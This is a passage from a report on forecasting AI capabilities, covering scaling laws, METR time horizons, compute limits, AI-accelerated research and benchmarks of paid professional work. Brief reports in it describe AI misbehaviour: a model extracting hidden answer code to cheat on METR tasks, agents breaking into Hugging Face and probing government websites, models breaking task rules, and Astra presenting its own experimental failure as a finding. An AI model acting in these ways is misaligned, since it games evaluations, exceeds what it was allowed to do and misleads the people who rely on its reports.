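- In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on maths helped in every other subject tested, while training on SQL, a database language, made maths worse.
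- *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a small model trained on puzzle games stayed poor at the games but improved by 21.8% at algebra.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code helped a model that could already follow instructions on most other benchmarks. A model without that preparation sometimes began to answer other questions in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.
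- *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) is closer to paid work. Agents trained in a simulated workplace also improved at tasks outside it, and the researchers credit the variety and realism of the training tasks.

The starting model may explain some of the disagreement. Huan's and Yin's main experiments began with models that had only learned to predict text, so they had a lot to gain from any practice at solving problems. Hu and colleagues mostly studied models that had already had such practice. All three groups also trained only small models, with at most 14 billion weights, while the largest models may now have trillions. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that transfer is possible than of how much transfer leading developers get.

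### GPT-6 Astra at the office

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a recent example of uneven progress. OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2. This test is adapted from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional assignments. The gap is modest, since on the usual Elo scale a model with a 45-point lead is expected to win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons.

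If one ability determined performance on every task, a model with much more of it shouldn't get worse at office work. But Astra may have done worse because it worked less on each task, taking 24 turns compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. It also scored about 90 points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, in which models work on simulated multi-week projects with thousands of files. Its analysis improved there, but its presentation got worse. Office work evidently involves several skills, and an upgrade can improve some while making others worse.

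### Games without instructions

Epoch AI suggests another test of the deep world, which is to find an unusual task that models haven't seen in training and check whether the generally strongest models are also best at it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is close to such a task. Its simple turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and that people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and on how many actions it needs compared with people.

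Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see and remember. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise a conversation that gets too long.

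Memory therefore accounts for much of the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and later dropped the oldest moves, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so for this model better record-keeping made more difference than extra reasoning.

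The standard harness is better for comparing models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, because an employer would use a model with whatever software made it work best. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

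This is some of the best evidence that general models can learn unfamiliar tasks, and it weakens the objection that they succeed only where developers have supplied many examples. It isn't conclusive, because outsiders don't know what Astra saw in training, and developers can train models on similar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are much simpler than the real world because they have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same result.

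## How far the trend lines can be extended

Even if AI's skills improve together, AI will become able to do the remaining tasks only if developers keep adding resources and those resources keep improving performance (premise 5). Researchers test this premise by measuring past rates of improvement, extending them, and looking for anything that might slow progress.

### Why more compute has kept helping

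A language model's error in predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) is called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, so the loss is small when the model gave the right token a high probability. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their average loss:

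L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws.

For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much compute. It raises the typical probability the model gives the right token from about 14% to 16%. Each further improvement in loss is smaller and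 takes more compute, but in the formula extra compute always helps.

A scaling law is a pattern in data, and no theory guarantees that it will hold for much larger models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, found little public evidence that the pattern had broken down. It estimates that the training compute of leading models has multiplied by 4–5 each year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about a thousand times as much compute as those of 2025.

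Loss doesn't measure whether a model can do a task such as drafting a contract, so the report also claims that once performance on a task begins to improve with scale, it usually keeps improving predictably. GPT-4.5, one of the first models to use much more training compute than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on the science benchmark GPQA, while tenfold increases in compute had recently brought gains of about 14%. The relationship is looser across companies, with differences in training compute accounting for about 45% of the variation in GPQA scores among models with different designs.

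This claim covers only tasks that have a test and on which AI has already begun to improve. If every model so far scores no better than chance, nobody can tell how much more compute it will take before scores rise. Epoch AI therefore calls its forecasts a minimum and says the forecasts can't give a date for AI that matches skilled people at every mental task. New methods also make prediction harder. For example, reinforcement learning made it far more useful to give models extra compute while they worked on a problem, which produced sudden gains on several benchmarks.

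### Four tenths of a benchmark corrected, then all of it solved

*AI in 2030* forecast that AI could solve maths benchmarks such as FrontierMath as early as 2027. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

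The scores of 5% and 97.6%, recorded 14 months apart, aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise, and the forecast date of 2027 was, if anything, too late.

The hardest level of FrontierMath stayed useful as a benchmark for a little over a year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Percentage scores can't rise above 100, so their trend line eventually flattens even if the models keep getting better. To follow progress for longer, researchers need a measure with no maximum.

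### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed rating models by the length of the tasks they can complete in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours counts as 2 hours long. For some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates instead. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a computer scores the results.

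METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in Epoch AI's capability index, to the model's success on tasks of different lengths. In terms of the logarithm of task length the curve is a standard logistic, and it can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 0.6. The model then succeeds on 60% of 8-hour tasks and 40% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 1.6 hours. At 99% the horizon would be about half a minute, which helps to explain why METR doesn't publish that figure. Measuring it would take a large number of very short tasks.

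A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

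The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

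The values in minutes come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original tasks and 214 on the larger set. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Still, the rise from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours in three years is far greater than any of these errors, and amounts to one doubling every four and a half months.

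### From 16 hours to a working month

The estimated doubling time for horizons depends on where the trend line starts. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days for 2019–2025, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The commonly quoted figures of about seven, four and three months come from these estimates.

A full-time working month is about 167 hours. Horizons must grow by a factor of 10.4 to reach that from 16 hours, which takes about 3.4 doublings.

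| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Month-long horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months | Early 2027 |
| About 4 months | 8-fold | 14 months | Mid-2027 |
| About 7 months | 3.3-fold | 24 months | Spring 2028 |

The dates are counted from METR's March 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, and they would be earlier if that model's true time horizon was well above 16 hours.

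Recent results have favoured the faster rates. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's forecast from early 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, allowing for some acceleration. A month after the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and the paper concludes that the forecast was too low. But a short run of fast growth may have a temporary cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. Developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning very quickly while that share was small, by moving compute from other uses, but once the share is large, the amount can grow only about as fast as their total compute.

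METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. The larger set has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them. If a model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time depends on a few long tasks whose lengths are mostly guesses. Solving one task more or fewer could then move the estimate by many hours.

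Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's before the model's release in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs. Counting them as failures may underrate what the model could have done honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for behavior employers don't want.

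### The same line on other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a computer can score. METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in 2 hours, since somebody who already knew the project would be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that scores fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Other researchers have found that success on office tasks falls much more gradually as the tasks get longer, so a single horizon describes those tasks less well.

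Large differences in level matter less than one might expect if the rate of growth is the same. Suppose AI's horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of its horizon for software, or about 10 minutes when the software figure is 16 hours. Reaching 16 hours would take 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at four months each and under four years at seven. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. But those fields already had benchmarks, and AI would never reach 16 hours on a task where it isn't improving.

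In November 2026 METR published a new round of measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) extended them to the skills involved in AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Performance lagged on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are some of the best evidence for the objection to premise 3, because METR produced the trend line that critics most often attack.

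OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of its staff's research tasks that agents completed without help. From March to October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4–8 hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four percentages, using the midpoint of each time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, which is close to METR's rates, but it was still far below 16 hours.

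The same rough fit puts the 80% horizon at about 15 minutes in both June and October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam criticizes the forecasts because, at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between those months than METR's trend would suggest. Two groups of tasks give only a weak estimate of an 80% horizon, and researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. But an employer who wants to stop checking every result needs high reliability, and the evidence that reliability is rising as quickly as the 50% horizon comes mainly from METR's cleaner tasks.

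### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February, argue that METR's data are equally compatible with progress that is about to level off. They fitted the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, with the curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂),

where σ is the logistic function. This curve starts out almost exponential, becomes steepest at a point of inflection, and then flattens towards a maximum of γ. Ge and colleagues' best fit put the inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

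Trend lines are difficult to extend because an S-curve and an exponential are nearly identical at first. For example, an exponential that starts at 1 hour and doubles in each period initially looks much like an S-curve that has the same starting point and initial pace but a maximum of 100 hours.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
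| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |

After three periods, the exponential and the S-curve differ by half an hour. METR couldn't detect a gap of that size, because Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval runs from about half to twice its estimated horizon. By the time the curves are clearly apart, the S-curve is close to its inflection point. An S-curve with a maximum of 10,000 hours would look exponential for much longer. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve because, with data only from the early part of the curve, small changes in the measurements produce very different maximums.

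Ge and colleagues' curve had much smaller squared errors than METR's line, 27 compared with 340, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, so an error of 10 minutes counts the same for every model, and the recent models with the longest horizons dominate the fit. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues' curve also has an additional parameter, and they judged both fits only on the data used to produce them.

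Later results do test the curve, because a logistic curve is at exactly half its maximum at its inflection. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, from August, had one of 137 minutes on the original tasks. A June inflection therefore implies a maximum of roughly four hours. GPT-5's horizon was about one and a half times as long on METR's larger task set, which would raise the maximum to about six hours. The simple S-curve was wrong within weeks, as Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

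The paper's more interesting model has remained plausible for longer. Ge and colleagues treat an AI system's ability as a basic level multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step, with a separate S-curve for each. When one technology levels off, the other can keep the total rising, and the combined growth from a series of such technologies can look like a single exponential for years. In their estimates, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning did so in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

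Only results from the second half of 2026 can separate the two forecasts, although the spring results were already above both. METR's November finding of continued exponential growth on checkable tasks counts against the predicted flattening. However, Ge and colleagues say that a breakthrough as important as reasoning would restart growth, so a defender of their model could attribute any continued progress to a new technology. That makes the model hard to refute, but its main point, that a trend that depends on a series of inventions continues only if people keep making them, is reasonable.

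### Chips, money, power and data

*AI in 2030* examined the inputs developers need and concluded that none would clearly stop the growth of training compute before 2030. Its figures provide less support for continued growth after that.

Chip supply is the clearest limit. Training compute has been growing by 4–5 times a year, but the total capacity of leading AI chips grows by only about 2.3 times. This can continue for a while because a single large training run used only about 2.5% of that capacity when Epoch AI wrote the report. If these rates continue for five years, one run will need about 40% of the total capacity if training compute grows 4 times a year, and more than all of it if training compute grows 5 times a year. Around that time, either chip production must speed up or training compute must grow more slowly. Longer training runs would help a little, but Epoch AI expects their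 length to level off.

Money sets a similar limit. The chips and buildings for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Spending has been doubling or tripling each year, so two more years at that rate would bring it to 4–9% of GDP. Investors might pay this if AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, but someone extrapolating the trend can't assume that it will be.

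The largest training runs will need gigawatts of electricity, approaching the average demand of a large city. Developers already divide some runs between data centres because one site can't supply enough power. Epoch AI thinks that suitable public text could run out before 2027, but that developers can replace it with images, video and model-generated text. Generated data works best for problems whose answers a computer can check. A shortage of human text would therefore slow progress less in maths and code than in work that is hard to score.

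Developers can also choose to pause training or withhold a model. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

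A pause shifts the trend line later but does not necessarily make it less steep. A one-month pause delays each projected date for a month-long horizon by a month, which is less than the difference between any two of the doubling times. Work also continued around the pauses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The pauses so far have delayed work by weeks. A binding agreement that lasted years could change the forecast more than the limits on chips or data, but the trend lines can't be used to predict whether governments will make one.

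### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also accelerate, even without faster growth in compute, if AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence that AI was speeding up AI development. It found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

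Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could also fit a steady pace with one jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to believe, but outsiders can't test them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison.

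Readers also have to take much of the analysis on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind several times. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and Anthropic's progress has only doubled, so the company clearly hasn't become 12 times as productive overall.

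The effect looks smaller in OpenAI's figures. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the difference may come from the choice of models. OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training without help.

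A faster pace of research may not sustain itself, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and each advance takes more effort than the last. For the feedback to sustain itself, each advance must add more research capacity than the next one requires. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when this would happen if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It must also use less computing power on the tasks it can already do, because the same chips have to cover more and more work.

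Tadepalli compares each kind of progress with growth in research effort. The efficiency of AI on a fixed task has recently improved about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, just above the 1 needed for self-sustaining growth. The corresponding ratio for taking over new tasks is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on which estimates are used.

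The higher ratio is uncertain. Tadepalli derived it from METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 METR tasks, which imply that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work people still do. If the remaining work is mostly judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run, longer horizons on well-defined software tasks may let AI take over much less of it. The model also assumes that compute for experiments never runs short. Tom Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026), who also separate what AI can do from how cheaply it does it, concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining.

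The greatest uncertainty in Tadepalli's calculation is how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The feedback never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations where running costs fell most slowly, but it did in 85% of the fifth where they fell fastest.

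## Tests built from paid digital work

METR's trend line is based mostly on software and related fields. To see how AI does on other work, several groups have given AI systems assignments that employers or clients pay for and judged the results. Their findings seem to conflict. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons on one test, but did so on only 2.5% of projects in another. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work and 9.6% on a test that covers finance, law, chip design and other fields.

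### Assignments with all the information supplied

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional assignments, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the largely digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Professionals turned work they had done into tasks. Each task includes a request, often with files to work from, and the professional's own finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a task in which the AI, acting as a police firearms trainer, writes a formal report for the chief of police on buying new rifles.

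Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI with the professionals on 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt blind against the professional's version. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts may sometimes have guessed which version was the AI's, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

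Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original September 2025 study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the later GPT-5.2 at around 71%. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score 50% without ties and somewhat more with them, because ties count in its favour. GPT-5.2 lost about 29% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless over 42% were ties. It was therefore probably at least as good as experienced professionals, on average, on assignments of this kind.

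That average depends on rather noisy judgements. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, and such disagreement tends to pull scores towards the middle. Some of the AI's losses were easy to prevent. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, and when Patwardhan and colleagues added a general instruction to check its layouts and calculations before finishing, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the request.

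A bigger limitation is that GDPval's prompts contain everything the AI needs to know. Employees often have to work out what a client wants, which of three spreadsheets is current, or whom to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialised company software or conversations with other people. When they gave the models less context, performance fell.

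### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of entire projects that freelancers had already completed. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They removed projects that were incomplete or unsuitable and added some from other sources, which left 240. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

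An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards.

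Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Of the failures, 45.6% involved poor, sometimes childlike, quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early. Some agents changed a house's design from one 3D view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

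By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Human Progress reposted an earlier version of the announcement that gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%.) Scale Labs gives no margin of error. If the 230 projects it uses for scoring were a random sample of such work, the 95% range for Fable 5 would be about 11–21%, and the rise from 2.5% would be far too large to attribute to chance.

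The improvement came from greater resources as well as better models. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. This is closer to how a company would use the models, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models themselves. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by its 15.8% success rate), compared with an average price of $633 for the freelancers' projects. The true figure is lower because many projects finished under budget, but it excludes the time somebody would need to find the acceptable results.

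Two projects illustrate the remaining failures. In one, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone looked carelessly made on close inspection. In the other, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen 3D model and made the attractive picture separately with an image generator.

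### Searching thousands of files

Two newer tests require the AI to find the relevant information itself. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of simulated multi-week projects, the facts are scattered across chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met the highest share of the marking criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met half of the criteria. Weaker models missed the relevant files or produced something unusable. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources, a mistake that is harder for a manager to notice.

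SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published GDPx on 2 November 2026. Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon* says it has 206 tasks. They span 11 fields and have a default limit of eight hours each. The business site Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The AI has to search about 2,000 files for the facts, as a junior employee would.

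Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. According to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, some fields use pass-or-fail scoring and others a continuous scale, and the overall score is an average over three attempts with every field weighted equally. The overall score is therefore not quite the share of tasks completed.

Law and finance were the hardest fields. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Without these two fields, Opus 5.5's average would rise only from 12% to about 15%, so it also did badly in most other fields.

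Some of the low scores reflect what companies allow their models to do. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model behaves as its users intend). Without those three fields, Astra would come first. But the alignment tests also found that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, which would matter to an employer.

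GDPx probably understates how well AI would do on everyday office work. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects AI to earn the most money soonest, and excluded government, real estate and insurance. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These start-ups know a lot about where models fail, and they benefit if AI companies conclude that their models need more data.

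Less information is available about Agents' Last Exam, a test connected with the RDI group at the University of California, Berkeley. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Fable 5 scored 22%, but says the figure came from Anthropic's documentation and not from a separate publication by the Berkeley group.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

One researcher's failed attempts to hand his tasks to Claude led Epoch AI to start a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the October 2026 results for six models on jobs the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the AI's work against the standards they expect from employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

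Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which Hong and colleagues count as failure. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the difficult ones, so they could be much less than 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In a pilot experiment, Astra set such a short output limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, so trusting the report would have been worse than having no report.

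Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. We would expect this if the objection to premise 3 were right. Astra can solve research-level maths problems, yet it mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery.

The 65% average leaves out one success. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps a test useful for measuring progress, but it also lowers the test's estimate of how much of the job AI can do.

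### Thousands of ordinary tasks

The broadest test so far comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech. The test covered nearly every type of occupation in O*NET, and its results were more favourable to AI than those of most of the tests above.

The study started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 (62.6%) for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six concrete examples of each task, about 150 words apiece, and checked that each one contained all the necessary information and needed only a written answer. The July 2026 version of the study reports results for 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

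Mertens and colleagues had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer the examples in at most 700 words. Five models answered each example. The judges were people on the survey platform Prolific with at least six months' experience in the occupation, who first confirmed that the example was realistic and didn't know that AI had written the answers. They gave each answer a score from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it:

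- **1–3:** not useful, because somebody would have to redo most or all of it
- **4–6:** useful after editing
- **7:** usable without edits, but only just sufficient
- **8:** usable without edits, and as good as an average worker's
- **9:** usable without edits, and better than an average worker's

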